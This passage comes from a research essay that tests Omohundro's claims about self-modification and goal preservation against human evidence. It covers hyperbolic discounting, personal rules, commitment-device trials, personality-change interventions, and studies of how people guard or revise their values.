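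The conditions that lead people to fix even one inconsistency are less common outside the laboratory. The traders in these experiments exploited the same inconsistency several times in quick succession, and people could see that they were losing money. An employee with a dominated health plan sees the bills from that plan but not what they would have paid under a better one. Berg and colleagues cite research suggesting that people learn slowly about the consequences of inconsistency, and that they face many important decisions, especially medical ones, only once. The pressure to become coherent may therefore be weaker in the most important decisions than in small, repeated trades.

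## What do personal rules do to a person's consistency?

Personal rules, such as diets and savings targets, can stop people from abandoning a plan when they are tempted. But the underlying conflict usually remains, and people who keep such rules often become rigid or look for exceptions. Commitment devices, which lock up money or attach a penalty to failure, help some people, but many sign up and fail anyway.

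### Preferences that reverse as a reward comes near

A standard formula for how delay reduces the value of a reward, used by Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose someone with k = 1 per day can have 5 on a certain day or 9 the day after. Ten days ahead, the 5 is worth 5/11 ≈ 0.45 and the 9 is worth 9/12 = 0.75, so they plan to wait. Once the 5 is available immediately, it is worth 5 and the 9 is worth only 9/2 = 4.5, so they take the 5. Their preferences may satisfy all four axioms at any one moment, but they rank the same two outcomes differently at different times, although they have learned nothing new about either. This is a form of incoherence over time. A trader could charge them a cent to exchange the 5 for the 9 in advance, and another cent to change back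 on the day. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for every day of delay would never switch, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same.

### Today's choice as a precedent

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people can overcome such reversals by treating today's choice as a precedent. If they believe that taking the 5 today means they will take it every time, they are choosing between two whole series of rewards. The table shows what four such choices, ten days apart, are worth to the person on the first day.

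| Plan | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 5 every time | 5.00 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 5.85 |
| Wait for the 9 every time | 4.50 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 5.94 |
| Take the 5 today, then wait every time | 5.00 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 6.44 |

Waiting every time narrowly beats taking the 5 every time. With only three choices, waiting would narrowly lose, by 5.66 to 5.69, so it wins only if the person sees enough future choices as depending on this one. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) notes that only hyperbolic discounting, the kind in the formula above, predicts this effect. Someone who discounted by a constant percentage would choose the same way for a series as for a single pair.

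The plan in the last row, to make one exception today and keep the rule afterwards, is the most attractive. A personal rule therefore works only if the person doubts that they can carry out that plan. The reason for doubt is that they will have the same reason to make an exception at the next choice.

Experiments confirm that linking choices can help people wait for a larger reward. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes a study by Kirby and Guastello, who found pairs of sums for which each participant preferred the larger, later sum until the smaller one came near. They then told participants that they would face the same choice five times and could choose differently each time. This alone led 33% to switch to waiting. When the researchers also suggested that the first choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46% switched, though the difference from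 33% could be chance. When a single choice determined all five, 84% switched.

Stein and Madden asked 252 adults to choose between hypothetical payments of $500 now and $1,000 later. Participants would typically wait about 266 days for the larger sum. When both sums came in three instalments, they would accept a delay of about 443 days on each, and with nine instalments about 715 days. The formula predicted these increases fairly well on average. But participants fixed every instalment with one choice, so the experiment tests whether people add up a series of rewards, not whether they treat their choices as precedents.

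Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that thinking about future choices can also weaken self-control. They offered students a free film rental, with a choice of highbrow and lowbrow films. Of those who knew about only one choice, 57.5% took a lowbrow film. Of those who expected to choose again the following week, 80% did. In another experiment, students chose between a cookie and a plain fat-free yogurt:

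| What students expected the following week | Chose the cookie now |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
| A yogurt | 90% |

These students seem to have preferred the plan in the last row of the first table, but they were too optimistic about keeping to it. When Khan and Dhar asked one group which magazine they would choose a week later, 67% predicted a highbrow one, but only 36% of a similar group chose one. Listing future choices therefore isn't enough to create a rule. People also have to believe that a lapse now makes later lapses more likely.

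### Why a lapse might lead to more lapses

Ainslie was vague about why a lapse has this effect. Bénabou and Tirole explain it through self-reputation, a person's beliefs about their own willpower. In their model, people learn how strong their will is only by facing temptation. Afterwards they can't reliably recall how strong the temptation felt, but they often remember what they did, so they judge their willpower by their past actions.

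Suppose a student has an essay to work on each of two weekends. Not starting is worth 40. Starting and then giving up is worth 45, and finishing is worth 100, less 40 for the effort. But partway through, the remaining effort feels like 50 to a strong-willed student and 57 to a weak-willed one. Before subtracting effort, finishing is worth 55 more than giving up, so on a single weekend only the strong-willed student would finish.

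Over two weekends, the weak-willed student has a reason to finish the first essay. Not starting is tempting too, and feels as if it were worth 50. If p is the probability that the student gives to being strong-willed, they will start the second essay only if

60p + 45(1 − p) ≥ 50

or p ≥ 1/3. A student who begins with more confidence than this, but gives up on the first weekend and remembers it, will conclude that they are weak-willed. They then won't start on the second weekend, and will get 40 instead of 45. Protecting their reputation is therefore worth 5, while the temptation to give up outweighs the benefit of finishing by only 2. So they finish, provided they think there is at least a 40% chance of remembering a lapse. On the second weekend they have no reputation left to protect, and give up.

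This explains why keeping records can help people control themselves, even when the records don't restrict what they can do. For example, putting cash in labelled envelopes makes it harder to forget having spent the rent money on something else. But someone who has just broken a rule has a motive to forget the lapse or excuse it.

Excuses are a problem because some are good ones. A person who is seriously ill should not go jogging just to keep a rule. Bénabou and Tirole therefore add days on which persisting is unusually costly, and find four basic patterns of behaviour. In all of them, strong-willed people persist on ordinary days and weak-willed people give in on very hard days. They differ in the other two cases:

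| Pattern | Weak-willed person, ordinary day | Strong-willed person, very hard day |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Persists | Gives in |
| Bright line | Persists | Persists |
| Compulsive | Gives in | Persists |

The flexible pattern is often the best, but it works only if people can later tell whether an excuse was genuine. Bénabou and Tirole show that if people can never tell, they lose some self-control on ordinary days, persist on some days when they should stop, or do both.

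In Bénabou and Tirole's model, compulsive behaviour is more likely when people have little confidence in their willpower and can't easily check their excuses. The examples include misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In the model, such people are afraid of discovering that they care too little about the future, though they may seem to care more about it than about the present. They can end up worse off even by the standards they held before the temptation arose.

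### Trials of commitment devices

Outside help can replace willpower or add to it. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer clients an account that paid ordinary interest but locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) used the same bank to offer smokers an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered some people at another Philippine bank a regular deposit plan with a penalty they set themselves, and others a locked account.

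| Trial | Accepted the offer | Average effect of being offered it | Results among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues: locked account | 28% | 411 pesos ($8) more in savings after a year | Half added nothing after the opening deposit |
| Giné and colleagues: deposit lost on failure | 11% | 3.4–5.7 percentage points more passed a test after a year | 66% failed to quit |
| John: regular deposits with a penalty | 27% | 585 pesos ($14) more in savings by the goal date | 55% defaulted and paid the penalty |
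| John: locked account | 42% | 148 pesos ($3.50) more in savings by the goal date | 79% added nothing after the opening deposit |

The average effects are encouraging. In the first trial, offering clients a locked account raised their average savings by about 80% of what they had held beforehand, though the estimate is imprecise. Compared with clients whom the bank had only visited and encouraged to save, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. However, people offered the account were more likely than those clients to increase their savings at all.

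The smoking result is stronger evidence of a lasting benefit, because the one-year test was a surprise and came six months after participants had recovered or lost their money. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, outside controls can prevent people from gaining confidence in their own willpower, but these smokers did better even after the control had ended.

The averages hide many failures. Of the 62 people who locked their savings until the balance reached a set amount, only 6 had reached that amount after a year. John describes a trial in Kenya in which Dupas and Robinson found a similar split. Offering women accounts with withdrawal fees raised their average daily business investment by 45%, but 43% of the women made no further deposits after opening the account.

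John argues that many people choose commitments that are too weak for them. In her trial, 80% of those who signed up for regular deposits chose the smallest penalty allowed. Nearly everyone either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Unexpected bills don't easily explain this, because they would have made people stop at different times. People whose preferences reversed and who recognized their own temptations were less likely to sign up, but also less likely to default if they did. These results fit Khan and Dhar's finding that people overestimate their future self-control.

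Ashraf and colleagues found some evidence that people sign up for these commitments because they want to become more consistent. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed a preference reversal were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account than other women. The difference among men was small and could have been due to chance. But some people may have opened the account to keep money from their relatives rather than from their future selves. The smoking contract avoids this problem because its main purpose was to control the smoker's own behaviour. Most smokers declined it, and two-thirds of those who accepted failed, so wanting to be consistent often didn't make people consistent.

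### Self-modification or a treaty?

On one reading of this evidence, rules are a modest form of the self-modification Omohundro predicts. Someone who always waits for the 9 does what they planned ten days earlier, so a trader can no longer profit from their change of mind. Like the resolute chooser in decision theory, they have made their behavior more coherent by adopting a policy.

But they still discount delayed rewards in the way that causes the problem. On the other reading, a rule is a treaty between conflicting motives. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, describes the will in Ainslie's theory as a "bargaining situation" among interests that only partly cooperate. A treaty's terms need to make violations easy to recognize, and such terms may not produce the best result in each case.

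Much of the everyday evidence that Bénabou and Tirole collect fits the treaty reading better. In one experiment, students were willing to pay less for entertainment if they had already spent money on it that week, but not if they had lost the same amount to a parking ticket. A separate entertainment budget may control spending, but it makes people treat one dollar differently from another. Another study found that many New York taxi drivers stopped work once they had earned a target amount, although a later study disputes this. A driver with a target works longest on slow days, when each hour pays least. He could earn the same total in fewer hours by working longer on busy days and going home early on slow ones.

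Some people also want protection from their own rules. In a study by Kivetz and Simonson, about a quarter of participants chose a prize such as a massage or a fancy wine over cash of equal or greater value. They explained that they would have spent the cash on necessities such as rent. Ordinarily, cash worth more than the wine is the better prize, because the winner can buy the wine and keep the change. These participants gave up that advantage because they didn't trust themselves to relax a rule against indulgence.

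A defender of the self-modification reading could reply that rigid rules may be the best policy for someone who has an unreliable memory and easily finds excuses. That is plausible for clear rules that work, but less so for compulsive behaviour, which can leave people worse off by their own standards.

The two readings predict different behaviour when a rule no longer applies. Suppose someone who has kept a savings rule for years gets a one-off choice that they don't see as a precedent, such as how soon to take a prize. If they no longer switch to the smaller reward as it comes near, their preferences have probably become more coherent. If they do switch, the rule was only preventing the switch while it applied. The smokers who stayed off cigarettes after their contracts ended are some evidence that preferences can become more coherent, but their craving for nicotine may have faded instead.

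Researchers could also gradually increase what a person gives up by keeping a rule. Someone maximizing expected utility would make an exception whenever the sacrifice exceeded the benefit, whether or not they had a good excuse. Someone keeping a treaty would hold out well beyond that point on an ordinary day, but would give in at a much smaller sacrifice on a birthday or a holiday, when an exception doesn't set a precedent.

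## How far can people deliberately reform themselves?

People can change their habits and probably their dispositions, but trials with better comparison groups cast doubt on how much intervention programmes add. People mostly want to become calmer, more diligent or more sociable, and there is little sign that they set out to make their preferences consistent.

The closest human counterpart to Omohundro's self-modifying agent is someone who tries to become a different kind of person, rather than someone who follows a savings rule.

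### From intention to action

Such a project starts with an intention, and people often fail to act on their intentions. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, cites a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions.

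Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour less than one might expect. Across 422 studies, intentions had a correlation of 0.53 with later behaviour, but some of that may reflect habit, since people who already exercise tend both to intend to exercise and to do it. Experiments that strengthen intentions are a better test, and Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 of them in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* A medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 64th percentile.

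Some of these failures happen because people forget. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. Other people remember but have second thoughts at the last moment or find a justification for giving in.

Many people also avoid finding out how they are doing. Few regularly check their bank balance or track what they eat, apparently because they want to keep a good opinion of themselves. The same motive could stop them from noticing inconsistencies in their choices. Monitoring helps those who can be persuaded to do it. Across 138 trials of programmes that encouraged it, behaviour improved by an average of 0.40 standard deviations.

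The best-tested remedy is the if-then plan, which links a particular situation to a response, such as "if I get home before seven, I will go for a run". In 94 studies, people who made such plans did on average 0.65 standard deviations better than people who had only formed an intention. The plans also helped people abandon hopeless projects, which is close to following the decision-theory rule of ignoring sunk costs.

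If-then plans work because the situation comes to trigger the planned response almost automatically, as it does with a habit. They bring people's conduct closer to the goals they already have, but they don't resolve conflicts among those goals.

### Choosing a different personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) reports that when questionnaires ask about each trait, about 85–95% of people say they would like more of it. The researchers asked 377 American students which traits they wanted to work on, then offered them weekly challenges for 15 weeks. A student who wanted to become more extraverted might agree to introduce themselves to someone new.

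Choosing a trait to change or accepting challenges made little difference unless students completed the challenges. A student who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to gain 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, while one who completed none could expect to decline slightly. Completing challenges also predicted gains in conscientiousness and emotional stability, but not in agreeableness, and it predicted a slight decline in openness. Among students who completed the same number of challenges, those who had accepted more did worse on every trait except openness.

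These results depend on the students' descriptions of themselves. The students also chose how many challenges to complete, and those who were already becoming more outgoing may have found it easier to talk to strangers. Randomized trials can rule out that explanation. In 2015, Hudson and Fraley reported two such trials in *Volitional personality trait change*. One programme had no effect. The other taught people to make if-then plans and helped them change in the direction they wanted.

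*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest early trial, which randomly assigned 1,523 adults to start a three-month smartphone coaching programme immediately or after a month's wait. Participants chose one trait to increase or decrease, and a chatbot gave them exercises and feedback twice a day.

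| Participants' goal | Change they reported (standard deviations) | Change that friends, relatives or partners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Increase a trait | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Decrease a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (not significant) |

Participants who started immediately reported more change than those who were still waiting, and the changes remained three months after the programme ended. The observers' reports are useful because participants might exaggerate their progress, although a partner who knows about the programme may also expect to see a change. Everyone could use the app after the first month, so the later results have no untreated group for comparison.

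More recent studies suggest that this gap matters. *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 2,094 people in all. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a three-month online programme of either self-improvement or self-acceptance, adding a waiting list from the second study on. People in both programmes moved closer to the personality they wanted and felt better about their lives. But people on the waiting list changed about as much, and did not differ significantly from the other groups.

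Krämer and colleagues suggest that their advertising for the programmes may explain this. An invitation to change one's personality may attract people who are about to change anyway, or it may lead participants to expect progress or feel that they ought to report some. Some participants may still have changed, since signing up may itself prompt people to work on themselves. But the finding makes a before-and-after improvement weak evidence for any particular method.

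An earlier review, *A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024), is consistent with this. Its supplementary analysis pooled seven studies of such programmes and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.43. The review also estimates that over three months, people who want to change a trait move by 0.14 standard deviations without any programme, and people in general move by 0.04. These figures come from different samples, so they give only a rough idea of how much the programmes add.

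Results also vary from person to person. *Interindividual Differences in Treatment Effects of a Personality Change Intervention on Life Satisfaction* estimates that, in a ten-week trial with 873 people, the coaching app made about 30% of participants more satisfied with their lives and 5% less satisfied, and had no effect on the rest. *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) calls for trials that compare programmes with an active alternative, measure behaviour as well as self-descriptions, and follow people for longer.

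### Workshops in rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops for people who want to think and act more rationally, so its alumni should be a favourable case for the convergence claim. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) surveyed 196 people shortly before they attended a four-day workshop, and 135 of them answered the survey again about a year later. The table shows some of the changes.

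| Measure | Change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Use of effective approaches to projects | 0.45 |
| Feeling that emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 |
| Happiness | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 (not significant) |

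Keys, a researcher at CFAR, decided against a control group because it would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year. Keys argues that the gains were probably not due to participants simply maturing. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at their age, and people who answered the second survey after 15 months had gained no more than people who answered after six. Missing responses didn't seem to distort the results much either. When extra reminders raised the response rate for two workshops from 77% to 88%, their average improvement was the same as in the full sample.

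These arguments are reasonable, but they don't address the problem that Krämer and colleagues later found. The CFAR alumni improved in emotional stability, conscientiousness, extraversion and life satisfaction, all measures on which Krämer and colleagues suspect that recruitment and expectations produced improvements. CFAR did run a randomized trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems. Keys warns that its small sample and many outcome measures make false positives more likely and may exaggerate the effects.

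The survey also included a few tests of reasoning. In one, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Of those asked before the workshop, 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those asked afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other tests covered anchoring, framing and overconfidence, but participants showed no significant bias on any of them even before the workshop, so these tests could hardly have shown an improvement.

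The study is therefore modest evidence that the alumni became more effective by their own account. It provides almost no evidence about whether they became more coherent, because it did not test whether their preferences satisfied the axioms.

### Knowing about one's own biases

People who want to reason better might start by admitting that they are biased. Most people see biases more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves.

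Most biases are still less common among people of higher ability, according to West and colleagues. The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points this out in response to a *New Yorker* article which implied that intelligent people are more biased in general. West and colleagues compared people who already differed in self-awareness, and didn't test what happens when someone studies a bias and practises avoiding it. Training with personal feedback has reduced some biases in other experiments. But the result fits the evidence that philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were not clearly protected from them. A person can know that an anchor will influence their estimate without being able to tell how far, or in which direction, to correct a particular answer.

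### What holds people back

One obstacle is that people can't directly control the mechanism they want to change. When Hudson and colleagues wrote challenges to increase emotional stability, an instruction like "stop feeling angry" seemed impossible to follow, so they asked students to exercise, meditate or keep a journal, hoping this would make them calmer.

Some changes may also be shallower than people's descriptions of themselves suggest. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) tested a programme aimed at these two traits. According to the abstract, the 165 participants came to describe themselves differently on both traits, but an indirect measure of how they saw themselves changed only for extraversion. In a post about the trial, the researchers mention another recent study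 in which indirect measures of emotional stability did change.

Psychotherapy seems to change people more. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a review of 207 clinical studies that found marked changes in personality over an average of 24 weeks, especially in people's tendency towards negative emotions. But therapists, too, have to rely on conversation and practice, a limit that a machine might not have.

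Another obstacle is that people may not want coherence enough to work for it. Among Hudson and colleagues' students, who could choose several traits, 60% wanted to work on emotional stability, 53% on extraversion and 48% on conscientiousness. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, less negative emotion, more conscientiousness and more extraversion together made up 77% of the goals in Stieger and colleagues' trial. Neither study listed consistent preferences as an option. But when other researchers simply asked people whether they wanted to change anything about their personality, about two-thirds named something, and they tended to describe it in terms of the Big Five traits, such as being more outgoing.

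People choose some of these changes as a means to other ends, much as Omohundro would expect. Students who are dissatisfied with college are more likely to want to become more conscientious, perhaps because they think it would solve their problems. Conscientiousness may also make people more consistent over time, since a diligent person is more likely to do what they planned. But a diligent person can still show the Allais pattern or choose differently when the same options are reworded. Even at CFAR's workshops, most participants practised the techniques on their own productivity problems.

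This weakens Omohundro's appeal to the self-improvement industry. Hudson and colleagues put American spending on books and programmes for changing one's personality at over $10 billion a year, but the customers seem to want calm, better relationships and successful careers. People accept rules of consistency when an experimenter offers them, as most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did. But they don't seem to look for such rules on their own, perhaps because they rarely notice losses from their inconsistencies.

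Fading gains are less clearly a serious obstacle. Among the studies with a later follow-up that Haehner and colleagues reviewed, the average effect was 0.31 standard deviations at the end of the programme and 0.37 at the follow-up. Gains were also no smaller among the CFAR alumni who answered later. But Hudson and colleagues cite a study in which wanting to change a trait did not predict change in it a year later. Few trials have followed people for more than a few months, so nobody knows whether most of these changes last for years.

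## Do people guard their current values or welcome changes in them?

People do both. They are reluctant to take drugs that would alter the traits they consider most central to who they are, but they willingly go to university, have children and join religions, all of which can change what they care about. They also tend to change more than they expect, so some of their values change without their deciding to let them.

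The claim about goal preservation concerns what people care about. Most self-improvement programmes aim to make people calmer or more diligent, and someone can change in these ways and still care about the same things.

### The argument for guarding values

The post *Preference stability* illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that if he takes it, he will go on to murder people. The later Gandhi might be delighted with the results, but the present Gandhi makes the decision using his present values.

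The argument doesn't depend on what the values are. Let u stand for a person's present values. If they keep those values, they will later choose a, the option that scores highest on u. If their values change, they will choose some other option b. Because a is the best available option by present standards,

u(a) ≥ u(b)

so the change can never improve the later choice by those standards, and will often make it worse. The argument assumes that the change affects nothing except later choices. If the pill also cured an illness, the cure might be worth more to the person than the worse choices would cost them.

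In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) limits the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Someone who studies medicine only to help people should happily give it up if another career would help more. Bostrom adds that an agent might change even a final goal to win the trust of others, to satisfy other people's wishes about its goals, or to avoid storing a goal that will hardly ever matter. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

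Bostrom adds that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and that some may want to change them to make them less inconsistent. This last case shows a tension in the convergence claim, because an agent that starts out incoherent can't become coherent and also preserve everything it currently wants. Someone with circular preferences, for example, would have to give up at least one of them.

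### Drugs, brain injuries and the self

The closest test to offering people Gandhi's pill is asking them about drugs that would alter their psychological traits. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of healthy young people, who were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as feeling at ease with strangers, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. *Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) reports figures from a study of 19 traits, in which participants rated empathy and kindness as the most fundamental. Only 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait.

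This reluctance may not show that people guard their values, because the drugs would have made them kinder, and Gandhi has no obvious reason to refuse a pill that would make him hate murder even more. Participants may have thought they were already kind enough, or worried that others would take advantage of them. Riis and colleagues also found that participants no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits when advertisements described a drug as enabling their fundamental self rather than enhancing it. People seem to object to becoming someone else, and the wording of an advertisement can affect whether they see a change that way.

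In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked which changes make someone a different person. In one experiment, 148 Americans each read one version of a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident, and said how much they agreed that he was still Jim afterwards.

| What Jim lost | Average answer (1 = completely agree he is still Jim, 7 = completely disagree) |
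|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognize objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

In a second experiment, 209 people imagined pills that would each permanently remove one trait. On a scale from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different), they rated the loss of a moral trait at 61% on average, compared with 52% for other personality traits and about 40% for desires, memories or perception.

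These judgments about identity don't show which changes people would accept, because people can favour a change that they think would transform someone. Among moral traits, people judged that removing psychopathy (74%) or paedophilia (70%) would change someone most, ahead of removing empathy (64%). Yet few people would refuse a cure for psychopathy in order to stay the same person.

The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a clearer case of guarding in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses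 them, she should regard the man who asks her to revoke the document as someone else.

The nobleman is imaginary, so he shows only that guarding one's values makes sense, not that people do it. Real examples often show something else. A post on Bostrom's argument, published by the IEET, a technology ethics institute, gives the example of smokers who use incentives and constraints to keep themselves from relapsing. But a smoker who relapses often still wants to quit. Such smokers are guarding against temptation, not against a later self who sincerely disagrees with the plan, as the nobleman is.

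### Choosing experiences that change values

People regularly do things that are likely to change their values. Some of these choices are less of a problem for goal preservation than they seem, because people may pick experiences that suit the values they already have. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of police trainees in England that found signs of this. The study suggested that training tends to strengthen values in people who already hold them more than it changes people who hold opposing values.

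Parenthood is harder to explain in this way. In Bostrom's example, someone who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they don't particularly value their future child now, or even like children. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the same decision in *Transformative Experience* (2014) to argue that the usual method of rational choice breaks down. Before having a child, a person can't know what being a parent will be like, so they can't assign it a utility. They also expect the experience to change what they want, so it isn't clear whether their present or later preferences should count. Paul suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out what their new life and preferences would be like.

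According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Agnes Callard rejects the idea that a person makes one big decision to undergo such a change and the transformation then unfolds by itself. She focuses on aspiration, the gradual work of learning to value something. A student might take a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She can't yet hear what she hopes to hear, and at first she may keep going partly to impress her teacher. The publisher's description of Callard's book *Aspiration* calls such motives "proleptic reasons". The student knows they are defective versions of the reasons she expects to grasp later.

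*The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Callard's book (Callard, 2018), sets out a dilemma about how people change their own values. If a person's new values follow from their old ones, they haven't really changed themselves, but if the new values don't follow, it is hard to see how the person brought the change about. Callard answers that a student learning to appreciate music takes her standard from the music lover she is trying to become, and understands that standard better as she learns. If this is right, people can have reasons to act that their present values don't supply, which the argument for guarding one's values doesn't allow for.

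The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child and then wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves, each with its own values. In a project description for the University of Bristol, he calls the values of each self a local utility function, and takes a weighted average of them to get the global utility function that should guide the decision. The numbers in this example are made up:

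| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that outcome | Average with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Average with weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Stay child-free | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The present self would rather stay child-free. Staying child-free also has the higher average utility when most of the weight is on the present self, but adopting does when half of the weight is on the future self. Someone who chooses this way can still maximize expected utility, using the averaged utilities, but doesn't guard their present values as Omohundro expects.

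The proposal needs weights for the selves and a common scale for their utilities, and the selves' values don't determine either. If Gandhi gave his murderous future self enough weight, he might have to take the pill. Because each utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, the parent's 9 and the present self's 6 are comparable only if something else fixes the scale.

### Do people see the change coming?

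People can't guard against a change they don't expect. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. This was true of personality, tastes such as a favourite kind of music, and the importance people gave to ten basic values, such as security and success.

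In a further study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay only $80 for a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay because they expect their tastes to last.

Jarrett (2013), writing for the British Psychological Society, points out that the researchers never checked anyone's prediction against what later happened to that person. The older group may have remembered more change than there was. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction, in which case their present score is the most accurate prediction they can make for each trait. The concert comparison is also flawed because people know whether their old favourite band went on to make bad albums.

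The study answers some of these objections. People also predicted less change than others remembered when asked only how much they would change as a person, which doesn't require them to guess a direction. To check people's memories of their personality, the researchers used another survey that had measured 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. This suggests that the memories were accurate and the predictions were not. But some of the measured change must be measurement error, so people who remembered about as much change probably exaggerated a little. The researchers did not check memories of values this way.

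*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) asked 155 college students to predict their personality and values a year ahead, and 203 students about to graduate to predict theirs four months ahead. On average, the students' scores changed by 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted.

They made their biggest mistakes about changes for the worse. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell over the year had predicted a gain of almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, but lost an average of 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained 13. The results for values were similar. For values, "worse" mostly means caring less about something, since people in a separate sample saw caring more as an improvement for nine of the ten values.

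Measurement error probably exaggerates these results too. Scores on the study's five-item personality questionnaire had a correlation of only about 0.80 over two weeks, too short a time for much real change. A ten-item questionnaire was steadier, at 0.92, and was the only measure that didn't fit the pattern of underestimated change. Even so, the optimism suggests that people may not guard their values more partly because they expect to change only in ways they already approve of.

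People also underestimate how much personality changes. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents thought personality traits changed less than almost anything else on the list. In eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people, average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more.

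### How stable are values?

Values change in adulthood, but not very fast. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. For each value, such as benevolence or power, they ranked people by how much importance they gave it. Rankings 12 years apart had an average correlation of 0.44.

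Even between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, the correlation was only 0.53. The true correlation over 12 years is probably somewhere between 0.44, if none of the movement between consecutive surveys was measurement error, and about 0.83 (0.44 / 0.53), if all of it was. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked their own values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, ranging from 0.48 among millennials, the youngest generation, to 0.64 among baby boomers.

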